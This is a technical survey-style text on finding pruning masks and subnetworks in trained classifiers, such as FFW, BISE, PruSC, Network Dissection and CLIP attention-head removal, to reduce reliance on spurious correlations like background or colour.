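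A subnetwork shows what the trained weights could already do only if it works without fine-tuning. The PruSC paper claims to find such a subnetwork, but its mask scored below the full network until fine-tuning. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, BISE's masks did not help on the two most skewed training sets, but they raised accuracy without fine-tuning on two others, from 33.4% to 42.8% with 2% bias-conflicting images and from 47.2% to 55.4% with 5%.

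Retraining and fine-tuning can also give different results for the same kind of mask. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* finds that fine-tuning consistently outperforms retraining when both use the same pruning algorithm and total amount of training. It attributes the success of reset subnetworks largely to low learning rates, which leave the trained weights closely correlated with their starting values.

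A mask that retrains well also contains information from the first round of training. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) studies networks that memorise their training set long before they generalise. The best subnetwork changed rapidly just as the network began to generalise, so training largely produced its structure.

### Masks over random weights

Even a subnetwork that works without retraining may be a product of the search. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues gave a small MNIST network random weights and trained only a keep-probability for each weight, much as Csordás and colleagues later did. The masked network reached 95.3% accuracy. They then replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign and scaled up the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones. This raised accuracy to 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for the same network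 with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, their best masked network reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for trained weights.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave each random weight a score, trained the scores and kept the top 30% of weights in each layer. A masked Wide ResNet-50 with 20.6 million remaining weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. Meissner and colleagues applied the same score-updating rule to BERT. A method used to find subnetworks in trained classifiers can therefore also build a classifier from random weights.

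Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If a random subnetwork is good with probability *q* and there are *S* of them, the probability that none is good is roughly

$$(1-q)^S.$$

If one subnetwork in a billion is good, the probability of finding none among ten billion is about 1 in 22,000. This calculation treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. The experiments fit the idea that a good subnetwork is more likely to exist when there are more possible subnetworks. Masks worked best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights, and the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. Accuracy also rose when the network was made wider but the number of surviving weights stayed the same.

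Several groups have since proved that good subnetworks exist in random networks that are large enough. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (Fischer, Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2021) describes these proofs and extends them to networks whose units add a constant to their input. The proofs approximate each weight of a target network with a sum of random numbers. For example, if the target weight is 0.37, a set of 20 random numbers has about a million subsets, and one of them will probably have a sum very close to 0.37. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the random network needs only a logarithmic factor more neurons per target weight.

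The proofs cover random weights, so they do not strictly apply to a trained classifier. But they make the functional lottery ticket hypothesis much less surprising when the network is large and the mask acts on individual weights. Some mask would probably give a less biased classifier even if the original network had learned nothing useful.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training. They found that pruned networks trained better when the removed weights stayed at zero than when they stayed at their initial values, and suspected that the mask mostly removed weights that training was already moving toward zero. To test this, they set a removed weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero during training, and left the other removed weights at their initial values. The network did as well as with ordinary pruning, or better when they pruned heavily. Setting to zero only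 the removed weights that had moved away from zero worked worse than choosing at random. So although a mask search doesn't change the surviving weights, setting the others to zero can have much the same effect as training them.

### How much information a mask can hold

A mask with *n* entries can hold at most *n* bits of information from the search set, which limits how much the search can add. The table compares this limit with the number of bits needed to memorise an arbitrary label for every example in that set.

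| Search | Mask entries | Examples | Bits to memorise the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFW over weights, Biased MNIST | about 531,000 | 36,000 | 120,000 |
| FFW over filters, Biased MNIST | 240 | 36,000 | 120,000 |
| BISE, Biased MNIST | 240 | 60,000 | 199,000 |
| BISE, CelebA | 3,840 | 162,770 | 163,000 |
| BISE, CivilComments | 46,848 | 269,038 | 269,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, MNLI | about 84 million | 392,702 | 622,000 |

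FFW's mask over single weights has four times the capacity needed to store every label in its search set, and a mask over BERT's weights has more than 100 times the capacity needed for its own. A mask with 240 entries could store arbitrary labels for only 72 digits, so almost all the information behind the high accuracy of FFW's filter mask and BISE's mask must have come from the frozen weights.

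At 99% alignment, though, the full network already recognised most unbiased digits, so it had clearly learned their shapes. FFW's result at 99.7% is more informative, because the network with a mask over its filters was twice as accurate as the full network.

### Searches at different stages of training

To test whether training the mask was enough by itself, Nahon and colleagues ran FFW on digit networks that had trained for between a sixtieth of an epoch and 40 epochs, at 99% alignment. Networks trained for less than one epoch had learned colour but not shape, and their scores stayed near chance when masked. After 10 epochs, the full network scored 16.7% and the masked one 46.4%, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points across three runs. The fully trained network scored 88.5% without the mask and 97.8% with it. Unbiased search data and a trainable mask were evidently not enough for FFW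 without features learned in training.

The barely trained networks may have contained digit subnetworks that FFW's search was too weak to find. Zhou and colleagues found good ones in a random network with half as many weights, but they needed learning rates of 20 to 100 and note that masks do not train well at typical rates. A weak search would support the claim about trained networks, because a search that cannot build a digit recogniser from nearly untrained weights must rely on features that training has already produced.

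The searches also fail on fully trained networks if the training data are skewed enough. At 99.9% alignment on Biased MNIST, only about 60 of the 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting, and the full network's accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing. FFW reached just 22.3% with a mask over weights and 19.9% with a mask over filters, even though it searched with unbiased data. BISE reached 15.7%. Ordinary training had apparently produced few usable shape features, although BCon+BBal, which retrains the whole network, reached 94.0% at the same alignment.

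De Moura Matos and colleagues suggest that no good subnetwork exists in this case. This is plausible for masks over 240 filters, but the results on random networks make it doubtful for masks over half a million weights. Fine-tuning raised BISE's score to 60.5%, so a subnetwork that hardly works before fine-tuning can still do fairly well after it.

Results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 show why a failed search is weak evidence that the trained network contains no useful subnetwork. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, BISE's mask left accuracy at about 22%. FFW, which had unbiased search data, raised the accuracy of a similar network from 20.5% to 51.6% with a mask over weights and to 52.0% with a mask over filters. BISE probably missed useful features because its search data were skewed. However, both studies started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so these features may have come from pretraining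 and survived the biased training.

Pretraining further complicates the BERT results. Liu and colleagues started mask searches from BERT at several points in its training on MNLI, removing 70% of the weights each time. Searches from the pretrained model were slower and ended with lower accuracy, especially on HANS. Starting after 20,000 steps, about 55% of the full training, worked nearly as well as starting at the end. Training on MNLI therefore helped, although masks over pretrained BERT were also competitive at lower sparsity.

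*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) looked for class features without searching for a mask. It measured whether each filter in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 reflected the digit or its colour more strongly. At a low learning rate, nearly all the filters that reflected the digit more strongly after about 10 training steps continued to do so, while those that reflected colour more strongly often changed. This supports the idea that a colour-biased network has units that mainly reflect digits, but it does not show that those units could classify digits on their own.

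### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining provides separate evidence that biased networks contain useful features. The best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a new final layer on a small group-balanced set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced the method, argues that ordinary training adequately learns the features that determine the label, and that only the final layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

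In the four-weight example, retraining on balanced data would increase the reliable weight and shrink the three spurious weights toward zero, whereas a mask could only delete weights. The new layer is still small compared with most masks. For a ResNet-18 with two classes, it has 1,026 adjustable numbers, although each can hold more than the one bit in a mask entry.

In the PruSC experiments, the method greatly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and ISIC. Since the encoder did not change, its output must already have contained the information needed to classify the difficult groups. But the original final layer could not use that information properly, so the improvement does not show that any subnetwork works as is.

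The encoder's output also still contains the spurious features. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested Deep Feature Reweighting on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

The objection about random weights also applies, though less strongly, to last-layer retraining. Ramanujan and colleagues note that researchers often use linear classifiers on random networks as baselines, because even random features can be informative. Retraining the last layer of an untrained encoder on the same balanced data would show how much of the gain depends on learned features.

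### Random and magnitude pruning

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested whether removing filters helps regardless of which ones are removed. They compared three ways of choosing filters in a digit network trained at 99% alignment, over a range of sparsities and without fine-tuning. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed filters at random, and more slowly when they removed those with the smallest weights first. Only removing filters by BISE's ranking raised accuracy above the full network's, and this happened around the sparsity selected by BISE's search.

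Sparsity alone therefore does not explain BISE's gain. But random and magnitude pruning use no labels, so comparing BISE with them does not address the objection that mask training is a form of weight training. A closer control would train BISE's mask on an untrained network with the same data and settings.

Ordinary pruning often makes a network less accurate on small groups. De Moura Matos and colleagues cite several studies in which pruned networks kept their overall accuracy but did worse on underrepresented or complex classes and groups. Other cited studies found pruned networks more sensitive to changes in the data distribution. A likely reason is that compression methods are designed to preserve average performance, which small groups hardly affect. However, the masks that Liu and colleagues trained with an ordinary loss slightly improved accuracy on HANS and PAWS.

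### Whether the masks are unique

If a trained network had one distinct module for the intended task, different searches should find roughly the same mask. Studies of ordinary lottery tickets suggest that there are usually many good subnetworks. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, trained and pruned a network five times from each of five sets of initial weights. Runs from the same initial weights differed only in random details such as the order of the training examples. Any two of the resulting masks overlapped about as much as random masks of the same size.

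At 50% sparsity on Fashion MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, about 10% of a mask's first-layer weights and about 7% of its later-layer weights appeared in all five masks. About 6% would be expected if the masks were random. The subnetworks also gave different outputs, so they were not the same network with its units rearranged. When Grosse and Backes removed some of the randomness from training, the masks overlapped more than expected by chance, even between networks trained on different datasets.

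The subnetwork found also depends on the pruning method. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) compared tickets across 28 combinations of image tasks and network designs and found that different pruning techniques produced different patterns of connections.

Debiasing masks may be more consistent, because the search starts from a single set of trained weights. Csordás and colleagues found high overlap between their masks, which suggests this, but they used the same method and settings for all of them. Another method might choose different weights.

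The debiasing searches suggest that masks of different sizes can work about equally well. At 99% alignment, FFW's digit accuracy hardly changed over a tenfold range of penalty strengths, although its masks removed different shares of the weights. When De Moura Matos and colleagues varied BISE's training schedule, its accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 96.5%, while average sparsity ranged from 17% to 22%. The smaller masks may still share a common core. Running FFW and BISE on the same trained network and comparing the filters they keep would show whether they do.

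## How much group information the searches need, compared with pruning flagged units

The searches that made a network less dependent on a spurious attribute all had some way to find examples where the attribute predicts the wrong label. FFW had a large unbiased data set, while PruSC had only clusters of similar images. Some interpretability methods offer another way to choose what to prune. They link units to concepts such as water or gender, and a person can then remove the units flagged as matching a spurious concept. The person has to name that concept but doesn't need a group label for each training image.

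### What each search uses

The table separates the information that trains the mask from information that researchers use elsewhere, for example to decide when to stop. The digit counts are for Biased MNIST at 99% alignment.

| Search | Search set | Group information for training the mask | Group information used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 oracle search | Digits distributed like the test data | The lack of a link between colour and digit | None by design |
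| MRM, practical version | Biased training set | None | None by design |
| FFW | 36,000 unbiased digits, or 437 faces for CelebA | A label of the spurious attribute for every image | 12,000 more unbiased digits decide when to stop |
| BISE | 60,000 biased training digits | A group label for every image, about 600 of them bias-conflicting | An unbiased validation set, where available, chooses the mask |
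| BISE without group labels | Biased training set | Predictions of a briefly trained network | An unbiased validation set chooses the mask |
| DCWP | Biased training set | Mistakes of a deliberately biased network | The true share of bias-conflicting images sets a weight on some datasets, and unbiased accuracy selects the model on Biased FFHQ |
| PruSC | About 10% of the biased training set | Clusters of representations | None |
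| Meissner and colleagues | Biased training sentences | Confidence of a weak model | A suspected shortcut, for one of the masks |
| Liu and colleagues | Biased training sentences | Confidence of a classifier built on a named shortcut | Results on the harder test sets decide which masks to consider |

FFW's 36,000 unbiased digits include about 32,400 bias-conflicting ones, 54 times as many as BISE had. Synthetic digits like these are easy to make, because a program can paint any background. With real photographs skewed to the same degree, someone would have to search about 3.2 million images to find that many bias-conflicting ones.

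BISE needs far fewer bias-conflicting examples, but an annotator still has to find them. When 99% of images are bias-aligned, that means labeling about 100 images for each bias-conflicting one. The number of labels is therefore a poor measure of how much group information a search uses, and the number of bias-conflicting examples is usually a better one.

### FFW and BISE on increasingly skewed data

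An unbiased search set can make a large difference, as results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 show. Nahon and colleagues ran FFW with an unbiased set on a ResNet-18 trained with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, and the resulting mask more than doubled accuracy. De Moura Matos and colleagues ran BISE with group labels on the same kind of network and saw no gain.

The next table extends the comparison to other levels of skew, giving percentage accuracy on unbiased test images before and after applying a mask over filters. The numbers of bias-conflicting images are calculated assuming training sets of 50,000 photographs and 60,000 digits.

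| Benchmark | Bias-conflicting training images | BISE | FFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 250 | 22.0 → 21.9 | 20.5 → 52.0 |
| | 500 | 26.9 → 23.1 | 23.9 → 57.9 |
| | 1,000 | 33.4 → 42.8 | 29.9 → 59.2 |
| | 2,500 | 47.2 → 55.4 | 43.0 → 61.0 |
| Biased MNIST | 60 | 10.0 → 15.7 | 10.0 → 19.9 |
| | 180 | 66.1 → 90.8 | 46.0 → 92.5 |
| | 300 | 75.1 → 92.2 | 74.2 → 96.7 |
| | 600 | 88.9 → 96.1 | 88.5 → 97.6 |

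FFW's search set is unbiased in every row, so its scores roughly indicate how well each network could perform with a good filter mask. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, as the number of bias-conflicting training images falls from 2,500 to 250, FFW loses only nine points, while BISE loses more than 33. BISE's search evidently misses useful filters that the network still has.

The gap is much smaller on the digits, even with only 180 bias-conflicting images. One likely reason is that the digit network's mask has 240 entries, while the ResNet-18's has 3,840. With 250 bias-conflicting photographs, each has a weight of 180 in BISE's loss, and the effective sample size is only about 310. There are fewer than three of these photographs for each combination of class and wrong corruption. The ResNet-18 had also trained for 200 epochs and may have memorised many of them.

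Differences in setup and variation between runs make the comparison less conclusive. FFW used unbiased validation data to decide when to stop, whereas BISE's scores on Corrupted CIFAR-10 come from the last mask, without any selection. The two methods also use different gates and information penalties. BISE's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.2 points at 250 bias-conflicting images and 11.4 at 500.

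BISE also removed far more parameters than FFW on Corrupted CIFAR-10, between 78% and 92% compared with only a few per cent. BISE's accuracy rose at the two milder levels, where its masks removed 90% and 82% of the parameters, so heavy pruning alone does not explain its failure. In the most skewed setting, FFW's light pruning was enough to cut the auxiliary head's accuracy at identifying the corruption from 89.7% to 10.7%, close to chance.

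Fine-tuning the surviving weights does not make up for a shortage of bias-conflicting images. With 250 of these images, BISE reached 34.2% after fine-tuning, 18 points below FFW, which left the weights unchanged. With 2,500, the gap after fine-tuning was under four points.

Researchers would have to run both methods on both search sets to separate the effect of the data from that of the method. De Moura Matos and colleagues ran FFW on skewed digits without BISE's group weights, and FFW lowered accuracy. They do not report results for BISE on unbiased data.

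The table is also only a rough guide to how many group labels a search needs, because both the original network and the number of exceptions change from row to row. A proper study would use the same trained network throughout and vary only the labelled images in the search set. Neither the FFW paper nor the BISE paper includes this experiment.

### Validation data as group information

A search can also use group information after training, to choose among its masks. BISE produces a series of masks as the temperature falls, and De Moura Matos and colleagues keep the one that does best on an unbiased validation set, when one is available. Building such a set requires knowing the groups, and so does computing worst-group accuracy on an ordinary validation set.

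The table compares the chosen mask with the last one. The scores are worst-group accuracy (%) for CivilComments and unbiased accuracy (%) for the other datasets.

| Benchmark | Original network | Last mask | Mask chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, 99% alignment | 88.9 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Biased MNIST, 99.5% | 75.1 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| Biased MNIST, 99.7% | 66.1 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
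| CelebA | 76.5 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| CelebA, without group labels in the search | 76.5 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| CivilComments | 59.6 | 67.9 | 80.4 |

On CivilComments, choosing the mask with validation data accounts for 12.5 of the 20.8 points gained. The chosen mask removed 26.0% of the gated neurons and the last mask removed 45.7%, so the search seems to have kept pruning well past the best point. Validation data mattered much less for the digits and CelebA.

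If the search saves one mask in each of its 100 epochs, this choice provides at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about a mask with 46,848 entries. But the choice uses a direct measurement of the goal, which the weighted training loss only approximates.

Waterbirds provides group information less visibly, through its balanced validation set. About 600 of the 1,199 validation images are bias-conflicting, compared with only 240 in a training set four times as large. A method can benefit from these extra bias-conflicting images without using group labels.

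Le and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.5% on Waterbirds by retraining the last layer on class-balanced images from the training set. They cite 92.6% from LaBonte and colleagues, who retrained it on class-balanced images from the validation set. The experiments differ in other ways, but the source of the images is the most likely reason for the 17-point gap.

Le and colleagues also list four methods that use group labels for validation but not for training. In their original papers, these methods scored between 89.8% and 93.0% on Waterbirds, while PruSC, which uses no group labels, scored 82.5%. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the standard training set, they scored between 83.9% and 90.3%, and PruSC scored 89.7%. The validation labels seem to help most when the validation set is balanced, although PruSC's unusual CelebA training set makes that comparison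 less reliable.

Papers do not always count these labels. Le and colleagues note that the paper on SELF, one of the four, lists the method as annotation-free in its results tables but mentions in its limitations section that model selection uses a small validation set with group labels.

### How Network Dissection flags units

Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017 to find image filters that respond to recognisable concepts. It uses Broden, a collection of images labelled with colours, textures, objects and other concepts. Most of the labels mark the exact region where the concept appears. As *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) describes, the method computes a filter's activation map for each image, a coarse grid of how strongly the filter responds at each position. It then enlarges the map to the size of the image and marks the region where the response exceeds a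 threshold. Bau and colleagues set this threshold for each filter so that only the top 0.5% of its responses exceed it.

The method then measures how well the marked regions match the labelled ones. If $A_u(x)$ is the region that filter *u* marks in image *x*, and $R_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept *c*, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |A_u(x)\cap R_c(x)|}{\sum_x |A_u(x)\cup R_c(x)|}.$$

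This is called intersection over union. Suppose that, over all images, a filter marks 1,000 pixels, 4,000 pixels are labeled "water", and 600 pixels are in both groups. The score is 600/4,400, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues called a filter a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

That threshold is lenient. If only 200 of the filter's 1,000 pixels showed water, its score would be 200/4,800, or 0.042, and it could still count as a water detector even though 80% of its response lay outside the water. Removing the filter might also remove something the classifier needs.

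To use the method against a shortcut, a person decides which concepts are spurious for the task and switches off the matching filters. For Waterbirds, the spurious concepts might be water, sand and trees. The concept annotations work for any image network and may already exist. But the shortcut has to be among the annotated concepts, and the person has to suspect it.

The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop. Removing every filter above a fixed score requires no group labels. If researchers instead try several cut-offs and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy, they use group labels the same way BISE does when it selects a mask.

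### Removing attention heads by their descriptions

The clearest tests of flagged units involve attention heads in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "an image of a waterbird". Its reliance on backgrounds therefore comes from its original training data, not from the skewed Waterbirds training set.

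Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that CLIP's representation of an image is a sum of contributions from its parts:

$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h}(I) + \text{other terms},$$

where $c^{l,h}(I)$ is the direct contribution of head *h* in layer *l* to the representation of image *I*. The other terms matter little. When the researchers replaced all contributions from the feedforward layers with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one to three points. Most of the rest came from the last four attention layers, which in the ViT-L version of CLIP contain 64 heads.

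Each contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's representations of text, so short descriptions can label it. The researchers' algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 descriptions generated by ChatGPT. It picks the one that accounts for the most variation in a head's output across images, removes that component, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were all about places, such as a photo taken in the Arizona desert, while other heads' descriptions were about colours, shapes or numbers of objects.

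Gandelsman and colleagues then read the descriptions and assigned each head a role. They replaced the output of every head assigned to geographic or image location with its average over a set of images, so that the output no longer depended on the image. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

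| CLIP version | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 37.2 |

Removing the location heads beat random removal in all three versions, but the gain ranged from 6 to 25 points. Random removal alone gained 10 points in ViT-L, although that figure is the best of five attempts, which favors the control. Choosing the heads required no group labels but took considerable human effort. ViT-L has 64 heads with up to 60 descriptions each, so reading them all would mean going through up to 3,840 phrases.

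*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) replaces much of this reading with a score for how strongly each component relates to a concept. It selects the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, which gives some protection against removing useful features. Averaging out these components raised both worst-group and average accuracy on a regenerated version of Waterbirds in every model tested.

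### Neurons that respond to the background

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, flagged neurons by which part of the image they depend on instead of by what they represent. They used an automatic tool to outline the bird in each Waterbirds training image. For every neuron in the last layer of a pretrained network, they measured how strongly its output depended, on average, on pixels inside the outline and on pixels outside it. The neuron's score was the inside average minus the outside average, so a low score meant that the neuron depended mostly on the background.

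A linear classifier trained on the skewed training set, using only the 100 highest-scoring of a ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 60.2% for a classifier that used every neuron. Average accuracy also rose, from 83.1% to 88.0%. This required no background labels, but the gain disappeared when more than about 260 neurons were kept.

Group labels helped much more. Darbinyan and colleagues used them to train a linear transformation that separated information about the bird from information about the background. A classifier trained on the bird part reached 78.7%, and further selection within that part raised this to 81.7%. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a classifier on images with balanced backgrounds, and it reached 82.9%. Flagging neurons without group labels thus achieved about a third of the possible gain.

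Selecting single neurons worked in the ResNet-50 because its background features were at least partly concentrated in particular neurons. In a control experiment, the researchers randomly rotated the representation, which keeps all its information but spreads each feature over many coordinates. When they repeated the selection after the rotation, accuracy was far lower. In DINOv2, a network trained without labels, removing low-scoring neurons made the classifier worse even without a rotation, apparently because its neurons mix information about birds and backgrounds.

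### Flagged heads against heads found with group labels

No published experiment appears to compare pruning flagged units with learning a mask on the same frozen network. The closest is in *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compared TextSpan with Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), a method that uses group labels to find attention heads.

LTC uses only bias-conflicting images, such as waterbirds on land. It finds the head that contributes most to CLIP's decision on each image, then compares the images CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. It classes heads prominent mainly in the mistakes as spurious and those prominent mainly in the correct answers as useful. LTC averages out the spurious heads and amplifies useful ones along directions taken from text descriptions of the two classes. It trains no mask or weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

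| CLIP version | Original | TextSpan | LTC, true group labels | LTC, predicted group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 73.3 | 61.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5 | 61.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

With true group labels, LTC beats TextSpan by 11 to 13 points, but much of its lead may come from amplifying the useful heads. Yeo and colleagues found that averaging out the spurious heads helped on its own, but much less than amplification did. Their score for TextSpan on ViT-L is also 11 points lower than the score Gandelsman and colleagues reported, and that higher score would nearly have matched LTC's.

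In a test on photographs of faces, LTC only averages out heads and amplifies none, so the test isolates the choice of heads. The researchers had CLIP retrieve photographs for prompts such as "a photo of an evil person" and measured the imbalance between men and women in the top 1,000. In ViT-B, the original score corresponds to about 68% of the photographs showing the same gender, and both TextSpan and LTC reduced this to about 59%. The two methods also scored identically in ViT-L, and LTC was slightly better in ViT-H. For gender, a person reading descriptions apparently found much the same heads as a method with group labels.

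LTC also needed few labels. Yeo and colleagues report that it could find the best heads with 20% of the labels. The dataset sizes they give for Waterbirds imply about 960 labelled images, 48 of them bias-conflicting. Choosing a few heads out of several hundred takes much less information than setting thousands of gates, so we can't infer much from this number about how many labels BISE or FFW would need. Last-layer retraining can need more. In experiments on skin images by Ahsan and colleagues, it worked with 200 images per group but not with 50.

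The predicted labels in the last column make the contrast between the two approaches less clear. Once someone has named the shortcut, CLIP can predict whether an image has a land or water background. These predicted labels worked about as well as true labels in the two larger models, but not in ViT-B. In another dataset, all three models identified gender with 99% accuracy. So if a person can name a shortcut well enough to flag units, a model may be able to predict the group labels that BISE needs.

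The closest comparison between a learned mask and pruning flagged units comes from the skin images. After fine-tuning, PruSC reached almost the same worst-group accuracy as Ahsan and colleagues, who switched off features that correlated with the coloured patches. Neither approach is clearly better on these images, but the networks were different, and Ahsan and colleagues removed sparse autoencoder features instead of the network's original units.

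Researchers could directly compare mask search with flagging on one ordinarily trained classifier, such as a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, with its weights frozen. They would flag filters with Network Dissection, train a mask over the same filters, and remove the same number with each method, using random removal as a control. Both methods would get the same small number of group-labelled images, for example 10, 50 or 200 per group. The mask search would train on these images, while flagging would use them only to decide how many filters to remove.

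Scores before fine-tuning would show which filters were the better choice. Then retraining both networks' last layers on the same images would show whether the difference lasts. The data should also contain a second spurious attribute that neither the group labels nor the concept annotations cover, because the two approaches probably differ most on shortcuts that nobody has identified.

### How each approach fails

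A flagged unit may have no effect on the classifier. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes automatically labelled neurons in a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite images by land use. In one layer, 42% of the neurons had the label "fishing". Removing all of them changed neither the overall accuracy of 95.26% nor the accuracy in any of the ten classes. Removing the neurons labelled "pink" or "purple", about 30% of the layer, had a much greater effect. The number of units that match a concept is a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on it.

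Conversely, a few units can matter a great deal without matching any concept on the list. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), switching off one to three neurons with the largest gradients or magnitudes shifted accuracy on individual groups. These criteria require no concept labels, but they don't explain what the neurons represent.

Many units have no clear description. Gandelsman and colleagues could not assign every head a single property, and suggest that some heads may have a coherent role only in combination with others. They also measured only each head's direct contribution to the output, so their method would miss a head in an early layer that could pass on information about the background through later heads. A learned mask does not have this particular limitation, because its gradients take later layers into account and it can remove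 many units together.

Yeo and colleagues found that the heads behind CLIP's mistakes on Waterbirds were different from the heads it needed most for recognising backgrounds. They conclude that the first group links backgrounds with kinds of birds, while the second represents the backgrounds themselves. Someone who chooses which heads to prune only from their descriptions may remove both groups and lose useful knowledge, even if the descriptions are correct.

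This may partly explain why TextSpan did badly on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animals, many taken against backgrounds that mislead CLIP. Removing flagged heads lowered accuracy on the harder photographs in all three versions of CLIP, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L. LTC, which reused the spurious heads it had found on Waterbirds, raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

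A learned mask, by contrast, can improve the classifier without anyone knowing what it removed. The auxiliary heads in FFW and BISE measure only the labelled attribute, and PruSC's clusters have no names. A higher score on unbiased images does not show that the mask removed the units that detect the shortcut, since BISE's digit network still encoded colour after pruning. Applying Network Dissection to the removed filters would help to show what they represented and would need no extra group labels.
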